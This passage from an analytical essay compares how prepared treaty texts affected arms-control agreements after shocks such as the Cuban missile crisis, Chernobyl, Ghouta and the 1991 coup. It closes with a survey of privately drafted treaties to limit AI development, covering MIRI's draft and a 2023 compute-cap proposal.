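The negotiators avoided a lot of drafting by relying on existing standards and communication lines. For the technical standards of the circuits and equipment, the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* refers to the recommendations of the international telegraph and radio committees. The wire circuit ran through the first transatlantic telephone cable and leased lines across northern Europe. Each side supplied its equipment with tools, instructions and a year's worth of spare parts. The two governments left maintenance procedures, and any decision to add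 another wire circuit, for their representatives to settle later.

The first American test message, sent on 30 August, was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet. The American operators could not understand Moscow's test message in Russian, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Later problems were more serious. The memorandum required prompt delivery to the head of government, but the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the White House had none until Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a connection during the 1967 war. The leased lines were also easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer driver reportedly cut the cable in 1965, and a thief is said to have stolen twenty feet of it.

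### How much time a draft could have saved

A finished draft would not have sped up the hotline agreement much. After the Cuban missile crisis ended, the American government took 45 days to present its working paper. It then waited 114 days for the Soviet answer and another 31 for detailed talks to begin. The talks took 45 days. A finished draft could have shortened only this last stage, and the diplomats would still have had to agree on the machines, the encryption keys and the costs.

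The 1962 proposals were useful mainly because they showed that both governments had already accepted the principle of a hotline in writing. The decisive change came in December, when the United States separated the hotline from general disarmament. This took no new treaty language and could have been done in April, but neither government had treated the hotline as urgent before the Cuban missile crisis.

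The hotline needed less groundwork than a test ban, which restricted weapons programmes and so required a way for each side to catch the other cheating. The hotline restricted nothing, and both sides could check that it worked by sending each other test messages. A government that distrusted a message could ignore it. Schelling later wrote that the hotline was "not a great idea, just a good one" (quoted in Thacher).

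## Why a text refused in 1962 was accepted in 1963

The Soviet Union rejected the August 1962 draft the day after the Western governments presented it. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to sign a three-environment ban. He also dropped the old Soviet condition of a moratorium on underground tests. The draft had not changed in those ten months, so it can't explain why he changed his mind.

Participants and historians have offered several explanations for the change, but many rely on pressures that had existed for years, so they do little to explain why it came in 1963.

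### The crisis first led to a different offer

In an essay published with Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* (1973), Michael Wright, a British delegate to the Geneva conference from 1959 to 1962, wrote that the shock of the Cuban missile crisis gave the "final impulsion" to a treaty, after the Soviet Union had refused a partial ban three times. James Goodby, the American official who wrote most of the August 1962 draft, largely agreed. In an interview from ADST's collection of diplomats' oral histories, he recalled the usual view that "looking down the atomic barrel" had made both leaders want to act, and said there was clearly a lot to it.

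But after the crisis Khrushchev first sought a comprehensive ban. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three on-site inspections a year, believing that this was an American offer. Arthur Dean had talked informally with Kuznetsov on 30 October, two days after the crisis ended, and the Soviets came away thinking that Washington would settle for two to four. According to the Office of the Historian, Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions without earthquakes. The Soviets' lower number may have come from those two.

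The table shows how the annual quotas changed, using figures from Burr and Montford and from Time's chronology.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

Diplomats from the three countries met in New York in January 1963. Kennedy had privately authorised William Foster of ACDA to settle for five inspections, but the Soviets would discuss only two or three. Before agreeing on a number, the Americans wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do. Goodby doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections, though he thought five might be possible if the inspectors had enough freedom. The talks went better on automatic seismic stations. Goodby took the Soviet mission a National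 Geographic map with crosses where the Americans wanted stations, and the Soviets marked sites in the United States.

The Soviet side wanted to settle the quota first. According to the United Nations record, the Czechoslovak delegate said in Geneva that spring that the quota was the main element and would open the way to solving everything else. In a joint letter of 15 April, which Rusk cabled to Moscow, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the two sides had reached an impasse over which question to take first. They suggested a quota covering several years and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow.

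Only four inspections separated the two positions, three and seven, but Khrushchev had told the British ambassador on 6 March that he would not add a single one. He had reason to worry about spies, since the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer working for Western intelligence, a few months before. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough for a treaty.

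So the crisis may at first have delayed the partial ban. Goodby recalled that officials had begun asking key senators about a treaty, apparently the partial one, and that most saw no problem with it. The Soviet offer of inspections interrupted these consultations. The failure of the inspection talks then removed the main alternative to the partial ban.

This failure explains the form of the 1963 treaty better than the crisis does. It explains Khrushchev's change of mind less convincingly, because the two sides had also failed to agree on inspections in 1961 and he had not accepted a partial ban then. In 1963, unlike in 1961, he had made a concession he thought the Americans had asked for, and he had been "burned", as Goodby put it, when they turned it down.

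### Washington in June 1963

In his speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced the Moscow talks on a comprehensive ban. He also promised not to restart American atmospheric tests unless another country tested there first.

*Memorandum for the Record, August 21* gives an inside account of the next few weeks. The State Department published it from the papers of General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the memorandum, few people in the government had known about either announcement beforehand. The promise on atmospheric tests was partly tactical, because American officials expected the Soviets to begin another series soon and the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964.

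On 13 June a group of senior officials, including Harriman, Foster, Bundy and Nitze, listed four main subjects for Moscow:

- a comprehensive test ban
- an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons to other countries
- a partial test ban
- a non-aggression pact

They spent the most time on the agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which the Defense Department preferred. One Defense official saw that agreement as a way to steer the government away from the comprehensive ban. Harriman was not optimistic about the trip and dismissed the test ban as "merely a star on the stage of events." Others were even more pessimistic about the partial ban because they thought it would do little to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

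Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, raised the partial ban. He and Rusk had apparently discussed it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They had in mind a tacit understanding that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless it decided that the Soviets were overdoing theirs. Two records available when the memorandum was written differ on whether Thompson had already told the Soviets this or only could tell them. If Thompson did tell them, he had partly answered Kuznetsov's objection that the draft left underground tests legal. This would help explain why Khrushchev stopped asking for a moratorium, but the evidence is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

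Support for the partial ban grew slowly over the next two weeks. On 14 June Rusk told the Committee of Principals that he had "no illusions" about a comprehensive agreement, and Taylor suggested that the Joint Chiefs might find an atmospheric ban easier to accept. On 20 June the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, questioned whether the Soviets would stop insisting on a comprehensive ban or nothing. The American and British governments agreed on 28 June to try for a comprehensive ban first and then for a three-environment ban with no limits on underground tests.

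Four days later, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of blocking a comprehensive ban and declared his government willing to ban tests in the three environments. He claimed to have proposed this before and said the West had then added demands for large-scale inspection. This was misleading, because his earlier proposal had included the underground moratorium and the August 1962 draft required no inspection at all. He also called for a non-aggression pact, but State Department analysts could not tell from his wording whether he would insist on signing it together with the test ban.

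American officials gave the partial ban "considerably more serious attention" only after this speech, according to the memorandum. The National Security Council was still unsure on 9 July whether the Soviets would agree to it.

Kennedy's speech is a plausible reason for Khrushchev's offer. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Goodby thought it reassured Khrushchev that Kennedy could speak for the American government. The memorandum also dates Khrushchev's first hint of a partial ban, in a conversation with the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak, to about 14 June, four days after the speech. But Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, and he praised the speech the day after the delegations initialed the treaty, when he had good reason to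 be gracious.

Delcoigne gives some of the credit to the Senate, where 34 senators proposed a resolution at the end of May urging a partial ban. The resolution called for the United States to stop atmospheric and underwater tests even if the Soviets refused the ban. Delcoigne writes that the resolution started the public exchanges that led to the Moscow talks. It can't have started the diplomacy, because Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send envoys six weeks earlier. More plausibly, it showed Kennedy that he already had about half the votes he would need for a treaty.

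### China, fallout and finished test series

Harriman came to think that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly because of his quarrel with China. On 18 July he suggested that Khrushchev, unable to get China to sign, would isolate it by getting as many other countries as possible to sign, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. A few days later Harriman called this aim "crystal clear". He thought it also explained why Gromyko had avoided wording in the withdrawal clause that would look like direct Soviet pressure on China.

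The Soviet dispute with China may help explain the change, and the timing fits. Deng Xiaoping was attacking Soviet policy in talks with the Soviets at about the same time as the test ban negotiations, and Ormsby-Gore had predicted in June that the outcome of the talks with China would decide whether a test ban was possible. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a Polish reception that the treaty was a way to call China to account when it tested its first bomb. *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum (Hughes, 1963), concluded that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb.

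But this is mostly American interpretation, and Kennedy had sent Harriman to find out whether the Soviets might act jointly against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev gave him no encouragement. Harriman reported that when he asked about China on 15 July, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where China was. Khrushchev also argued that having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. He may have been hiding his concern. The treaty itself also made the quarrel worse, so the hostility of late July and August was partly a result of the treaty.

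Public fear of fallout had been growing since 1954. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Wright remembered tens of thousands of letters reaching the Geneva delegates, including one complaining that the elk were becoming too radioactive to eat. Khrushchev told Harriman that a test ban would assure the public that nobody was contaminating the atmosphere any further, and called this a big thing. Fear of fallout explains why a treaty that left out underground tests was still worth having, but not the change between 1962 and 1963, because people were just as worried when Kuznetsov rejected the draft.

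Both governments had also finished large test series. They tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and an American series in the Pacific was still under way when the Western governments presented their draft. In July 1963 Khrushchev said that there had been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue. The timing fits this explanation, but it is weak on the American side, because the American government was still planning the atmospheric tests it was prepared to give up. On 18 June officials made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at the Johnston Island site, according to the State Department's *June 1963* document list. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his *Office Diary* (1963) a meeting on 21 June about the shots proposed for the 1964 atmospheric series.

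### How much the crisis explains

Burr and Montford write that the crisis made both sides more interested in a test ban, that the dispute over inspections ruled out a comprehensive one, and that secret letters and Kennedy's speech then "broke the ice". In a briefing for the Joint Chiefs on 30 July 1963, the CIA explained the Soviet decision without relying on the crisis, citing China, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the hope that calmer relations in Europe would allow cuts in defence spending.

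In the undergraduate thesis *Back from the Brink*, Weil (2011) tests the Cuban missile crisis as an explanation against rivals such as the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. Weil treats each year from 1955 to 1963 as a separate case and concludes that leaders are most likely to revise their beliefs after a major "formative event" like the crisis. The method is limited because only one of the nine years followed such a crisis, and several other things had also changed by then.

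A Soviet record, the Wilson Center's *Reception of UN General Secretary U Thant* (1963), offers a little support. On the day of the signing, Khrushchev told U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, that humanity would inevitably have to choose between a destructive nuclear war and the search for agreements. He seems to have had the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in mind, but one would expect him to say this to the head of the United Nations on such an occasion anyway.

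The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to reach some agreement. It is harder to show that the treaty depended on it. The crisis was not enough by itself, because Khrushchev kept rejecting the treaty he later accepted for another eight months.

### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate

The American government could respond quickly to Khrushchev's offer because its agencies had already argued over the text. Goodby and a junior colleague, Thomas Pickering, wrote the draft in the summer of 1962 and took it through five versions with the British before showing it to the Defense Department. Goodby remembered hardly any trouble from the Pentagon and assumed that Kennedy had told it to cooperate. When he wanted Kennedy to hear an idea, he would give it to the British embassy, which passed it to Macmillan, who raised it with the president. Goodby gave this account of his own success decades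 later, but if it is accurate, the arrangement helps explain why the two governments rarely disagreed about the text.

The Joint Chiefs were harder to win over. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing in all environments. On 9 July Taylor again questioned the value of an atmospheric ban, and Kennedy told him that the matter was settled and that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S." Kennedy then discussed the Chiefs' opposition privately with Taylor, McNamara and Vice President Lyndon Johnson, in a taped conversation described by the Acronym Institute (2007).

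On 12 August the Chiefs supported ratification on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. Carl Kaysen later called this a "high price". The Atomic Energy Commission had prepared for part of it in February, before anyone had decided to negotiate a limited ban, by drawing up a plan to keep test sites and laboratories ready under a treaty. The resulting programme lasted until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. The conditions also made it unlikely that the United States would hold back on underground testing, as Thompson had suggested it might.

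By 21 July officials believed that most of the key senators supported the treaty, and Kennedy sent several senators to Moscow for the signing. Edward Teller's public criticism still worried the administration. At a White House meeting on 30 July, Seaborg proposed polling Nobel Prize winners, expecting a large majority in favour (Smith, 1963, *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*). Khrushchev thought senators would find it hard to be seen opposing a test ban. On 24 September the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than the two-thirds required. A comprehensive treaty would have had a much harder time, because conservatives in both parties were already attacking its inspection terms as too weak that spring.

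### A draft without an opening, and an opening without a draft

Without a political opening, the draft made no progress in the months before July 1963. Goodby said his text had been on the table for a year and the Russians had shown no interest. Eisenhower's 1959 offer and the Kennedy–Macmillan offer of 1961 had also failed. The standing offer may have helped to create the opening, though. By the summer of 1963 Khrushchev knew that the West had already proposed a ban requiring no inspectors, and on 15 July he said there were no differences over it. But he would have known this from the 1961 offer too, which came without a treaty text.

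No one can know how much longer the treaty would have taken if Washington had had no draft when Khrushchev made his offer, but the pace of work in 1962 gives a rough idea. The Principals discussed an atmospheric ban as a fallback on 24 July 1962, and the two governments tabled the finished text 34 days later. If officials had started on 2 July 1963 and worked at that speed, they would have finished on 5 August, the day the foreign ministers actually signed the treaty. They might have worked faster under pressure, or simply amended the Soviet draft. But the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department would have been arguing over new wording when both had doubts about the partial ban.

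The three governments would probably still have reached a treaty some weeks later. The delay would have mattered if something had ended the chance for agreement in the meantime, such as the new Soviet test series that American officials expected. Rusk may have had this risk in mind on 9 July, when he asked that Harriman be able to conclude an atmospheric ban "on the spot".

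## Prepared texts and studies in later shocks

The August 1962 draft happened to match what Khrushchev was willing to sign a year later. When later shocks came, what governments had ready ranged from no text to a treaty already in force. They had non-binding guidelines when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and a treaty with its own inspectors when chemical weapons were used in Syria in 2013. A protocol on biological weapons was nearly complete in 2001, but the American government rejected it less than two months before someone began mailing anthrax to journalists and politicians. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents made large nuclear cuts within weeks without negotiating any text.

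### Chernobyl and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing for nearly three days while fallout spread across Europe. On 26 September, 153 days after the accident, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires a state to warn of a nuclear accident that could contaminate another country, and the other sets rules for requesting and giving emergency help. Fifty countries signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

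The IAEA had long worked on the subject. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* mentions an assistance plan of 1959, an agreement with four Nordic countries in 1963 and model agreements circulated in 1967. In 1982 a group of experts asked for a standard set of terms that countries could copy into agreements with their neighbours or accept on the spot during an emergency. The agency published the result as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A second group wrote the agency's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which covered warnings between neighbouring countries. Soviet experts took part in the 1982 meeting and in the second group.

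The 1986 drafters kept much of this material, as a comparison with the convention texts in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows.

| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | Releases that have crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same test, applied to a list of facilities and activities |
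| Practical trigger for a warning | The plant alerts the authorities outside it, and its emergency planning zone crosses the border | None |
| What to tell other countries | Seven items, such as the time, the type of release and the weather | Much the same, plus the presumed cause and the release's expected behaviour |
| Joint planning and exercises | A full chapter | None |
| Control of foreign helpers | The requesting state has overall control; the helpers' own leader directs them day to day | The same |
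| Cost of help | The requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Helpers may offer free help, considering the needs of poorer countries; otherwise the requesting state pays |
| Liability | The requesting state handles claims against the helpers | The same, and it compensates them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment; states may opt out |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice; states may opt out |

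The assistance convention covers almost every heading of the 1984 guidelines, often in very similar wording. The notification convention took over the definition of a reportable accident and most of the list of information, but left out the practical trigger and the joint planning. Argentina's expert complained at the last drafting meeting that these recommendations were missing. Iran's expert had proposed mentioning advance emergency planning, but withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected.

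The missing trigger was a serious weakness. The experts from Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted a state to warn others whenever it had to protect its own population outside the plant. The convention instead lets the government that has the accident judge whether it could matter to other countries. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay in April on a failure to see how large the accident was and that the contamination would cross the border. A government that made the same mistake under the convention could delay its warning just as long.

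Drafting took only a small part of the 153 days. The agency's Board of Governors called for the conventions after 25 days, and experts from 62 countries met 61 days later. They finished both texts in 25 days, working from drafts by the agency's staff that the Australian expert called invaluable. The special conference adopted both conventions 42 days later.

The experts' hardest dispute was about accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines did not address. Most delegations wanted the duty to warn to cover every kind of nuclear accident. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an indirect one. On the last day the experts agreed on an extra article under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. The five nuclear powers later promised to report such accidents. India's expert still thought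 the text would let some countries get away with what they wanted.

The guidelines are probably why the experts needed less than a month, but not why governments wanted conventions. The American expert recalled that his government had proposed such agreements in 1981, and said that other countries had not been ready until the previous few months. The guidelines also hadn't led the Soviet government to give warning in April. "There is a difference between guidelines and an obligation," said Hans Blix, the agency's director general. The guidelines were only recommendations for agreements between neighbours, so the Soviet government had broken no promise.

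The conventions also required fairly little of governments. No country had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and each could decide whether to help in an emergency. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987. Governments postponed the harder question of who should pay for damage abroad, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensating Western Europe.

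### Syria and a treaty already in force

On 21 August 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets containing the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons* (Mauroni, 2017) cites an estimate of more than 1,400 dead. President Barack Obama threatened military strikes. The Syrian government then admitted that it had chemical weapons and agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. On 14 September, 24 days after the attack and following three days of talks in Geneva, the American and Russian foreign ministers announced a plan to remove the weapons (Al-Monitor, 2013).

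The plan, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), is only a few pages long because the convention supplied most of the rules. The OPCW already had inspectors to enforce them. Under the convention, a country that joins after the normal deadline for destroying its weapons must destroy them as soon as possible, and the OPCW's Executive Council decides the order of destruction and how to check it. The two governments could therefore concentrate on dates and special powers. They gave Syria a week to list its weapons and set the first half of 2014 as the target for eliminating them. They also wanted inspectors to have an "immediate and unfettered right" to visit any site.

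Syria deposited its accession on the day of the agreement and asked to apply the convention immediately, a month before it formally took effect there, according to a United Nations (2013) chronology. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September.

American and Russian experts had also been discussing the stockpile confidentially for a year before the attack. *Pentagon Official Reviews Success in Counter-WMD Program* (Pellerin, 2014) gives the account of Andrew Weber, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the issue. The experts, working under the two countries' security councils, produced a detailed plan for destroying the weapons, known as the "universal matrix". In 2012 Weber's department calculated that the whole stockpile would fit on fewer than 200 trucks. Weber said that when the foreign ministers met, "they had the plan off the shelf."

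The equipment was nearly ready too. In December 2012 officials asked what the United States could do if it had to help destroy Syrian chemicals. Engineers started building a transportable neutralisation system in February 2013 and had a prototype by June, according to the American military news service DVIDS.

Weber was praising his own department shortly before leaving it, but the framework also names the universal matrix as the basis for a workable plan and mentions a "shared assessment" of the types and amounts of weapons. Bleek, drawing partly on his own government service, likewise traces the technical and diplomatic foundations to the year before the attack. So the American and Russian governments largely agreed on the facts before they negotiated, as their predecessors never had about underground tests.

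The groundwork had not produced an agreement after earlier attacks. Mauroni lists a dozen alleged chemical incidents between October 2012 and May 2013. Ghouta was much deadlier, and it was followed by a threat of force. The agreement was also unusual in that the two governments negotiating it gave up none of their own weapons. Syria, which had to give up its stockpile, was fighting a civil war and facing American strikes.

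Carrying out the plan took much longer than agreeing on it. The Americans had considered destroying the chemicals in Jordan, and planners did not decide to destroy them on a ship, the *Cape Ray*, until November 2013. The crew finished on 19 August 2014, seven weeks after the target period ended. In October the OPCW was still dealing with production sites and gaps in Syria's declaration. Syrian forces later dropped chlorine bombs, and Mauroni also mentions an alleged nerve agent attack in April 2017. The preparations helped other countries remove the chemicals Syria had declared, but could not make its government declare everything.

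### The biological weapons protocol and the anthrax letters

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By early 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of brackets around disputed wording. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a shorter compromise to replace it, which provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. He presented this 210-page "composite text" on 30 March, according to Rissanen (2001) in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, and the next session ended with applause.

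On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. USINFO (2001), an American government news service, quoted him as saying of its verification measures that "no modification of them would allow them to achieve their objectives". The United States also refused to keep negotiating a protocol of this kind. Rissanen (2001) writes in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* that the other countries decided not to "do a Kyoto", meaning finish an agreement without the Americans. The negotiating group could not even agree on its final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

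After six and a half years of work, governments had still not agreed on the protocol's text. The draft looked almost finished because Tóth had removed the brackets by choosing between their positions himself. Even if the Americans had stayed, some other countries might have blocked the protocol, because those countries were still holding out for changes that would have weakened the existing controls.

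Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people that autumn, soon after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. The letters did not change the American position on the biological weapons protocol. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States had rejected the protocol partly because it considered the text inadequate against terrorists and hostile states. An anonymous attacker fitted that argument well, since the protocol dealt with what governments did. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters.

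The members of the convention held a review conference from 19 November to 7 December but failed to agree on a final declaration. They never resumed negotiations on Tóth's text. The shock had increased demand for protection against biological attack, but the most important government had just called the remedy in the prepared text useless.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 19 August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed two days later, but it left the American government worried about who would control the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in several Soviet republics.

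President George H. W. Bush announced his response on television on 27 September, 37 days after the coup failed. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October by announcing similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Neither man signed anything. By July 1992 the United States had brought the withdrawn weapons back to its own territory.

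The American government had done some groundwork. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had earlier proposed getting rid of nuclear artillery, but Pentagon officials had turned him down. Both countries had also just signed START, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, after nine years of talks. But START did not cover the short-range weapons, and nobody had drafted a treaty on them.

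The presidents could act quickly because each could order most of the cuts himself. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose, since Germany had reunified and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe. In the same speech Bush proposed that both sides eliminate land-based missiles carrying several warheads. That required a treaty, START II, which took until January 1993 to sign and never entered into force.

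Because the two sides avoided negotiations, neither could check the other's cuts or legally hold it to them. American officials have since accused Russia of not carrying out all of its promises, and no inspector has been able to settle whether it did.

### Twenty years of seismic trials

The Soviet halt to testing helped reopen the question of a comprehensive test ban. By then scientists had spent fifteen years studying how to monitor one. The disarmament conference in Geneva, the successor to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, had created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic records. The group kept meeting through years when no government was negotiating a ban.

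The conference told the group not to judge whether such a system would be good enough to police a treaty. This spared its members the question of acceptable risk, which the experts of 1958 had ended up answering for their governments. They also had time to try out their ideas:

- From October to December 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged short messages with measurements such as the arrival times of seismic waves.
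- From April to June 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries sent complete recordings as well. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed them and then had to reconcile their results, which proved cumbersome.
- In January 1995 the group started a third trial with a single data centre near Washington. A primary network sent data continuously, and an auxiliary network supplied recordings on request.

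Treaty negotiations had begun in Geneva in January 1994, so the third trial ran alongside them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, uses the same arrangement. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and one international data centre, now in Vienna. The centre distributes and analyses the data, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Because scientists from many countries had already run the design together, the negotiators did not have to repeat the arguments of 1958 and 1959 about what an unbuilt network could detect.

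The trials were probably not essential, though. The treaty also provides for 151 stations that detect sound waves in the oceans and the air or collect radioactive particles. Experts planned these networks during the negotiations, although no international group had tested comparable ones. National agencies had used the techniques for decades, which must have helped.

Even with the monitoring largely worked out, the negotiations lasted more than two and a half years. Governments argued over whether to allow very small explosions, whether China could keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and how many votes to require for sending inspectors. In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, replaced the bracketed draft with his own compromise, much as Tóth did five years later. The five nuclear powers accepted Ramaker's text with changes. India blocked it in Geneva, so Australia took it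 to the General Assembly. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some have not.

### What the comparison can show

| Case | What existed beforehand | Kind of text | Days from shock to agreement | What still took time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Non-binding terms written by experts | 153 | The dispute over weapons accidents; compensation for damage abroad |
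| Coup in Moscow, 1991 | Ideas inside the American government | No treaty text | 37 to Bush's announcement, 45 to Gorbachev's reply | Withdrawing the weapons; nobody ever verified the cuts |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Six and a half years of talks | Chairman's compromise | No agreement | The parties never resumed the talks |
| Ghouta, 2013 | The convention, its inspectors and a joint technical plan | Treaty in force | 24 | Destroying the chemicals; gaps in Syria's declaration |
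| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Seismic trials since 1984 | Technical reports and earlier drafts | No single shock | Small explosions, inspections and entry into force |

The anthrax case shows that a shock does not always lead to an agreement, even when a long, detailed text exists. The cuts of 1991 show that governments can sometimes act quickly without a treaty text, at least when they are willing to do without verification. The small number of cases doesn't weaken these two points, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule.

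Syria, the best-prepared case in the table, was also the fastest, which fits the claim that preparation makes agreement faster. The 1963 test ban, which had a complete draft, took 270 days from the end of the missile crisis. But the second fastest case had no treaty text at all. The order would be explained at least as well if governments move quickly when an agreement requires them to give up little. The United States and Russia gave up nothing in Syria, and in 1991 the Americans gave up weapons they no longer much wanted.

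The choice of cases also favours preparation, because they are well known and most of the shocks led to some action. A fair test would need all the texts and studies that governments prepared for shocks that never came, and all the shocks that led to nothing. The chemical disaster at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, but according to Watanabe, in 1987 the UN Environment Programme was still only proposing conventions on chemical accidents, modelled on the two that followed Chernobyl. The lack of a prepared text may have slowed governments, but other countries also had less reason to demand a treaty because the gas had not crossed a border.

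Comparing different parts of the same negotiation avoids some of these problems, because the shock and the governments are the same. In 1986 the experts had guidelines for emergency assistance but none for weapons accidents, and they agreed on weapons accidents only on the last day. In the talks of 1994 to 1996, the seismic network caused less trouble than the rules for inspections. This suggests that groundwork saves time on the subjects it covers. But experts may have prepared those subjects because governments already found them easier to discuss. For example, the American government let its experts write rules for lending radiation detectors years before it would let them mention a nuclear weapon.

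## Treaty texts already written for AI

A government that wanted to limit AI development in a hurry could start from several texts, but the only ones that would impose such limits are privately written drafts. The most detailed draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles. Its four authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI expects that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a halt to work towards such systems, possibly for decades.

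### The compute cap of 2023

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. More training compute has generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so treaty drafters have mostly chosen to limit compute instead.

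*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty with fourteen articles. Governments would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and regulate those above 10^21. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. The draft provides for a hotline between leaders in one sentence and leaves the inspection rules and the international agency to later "good-faith negotiations".

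Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A government that joined this treaty now would have to shut down models in everyday use and find a way to recover the downloaded copies. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by restricting new training while letting people keep running existing models.

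### Fifteen council members or two

MIRI published an earlier version with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The agency's executive council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote.

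In the November 2025 version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body, under a director-general, manages the details. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries' participation matters most and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

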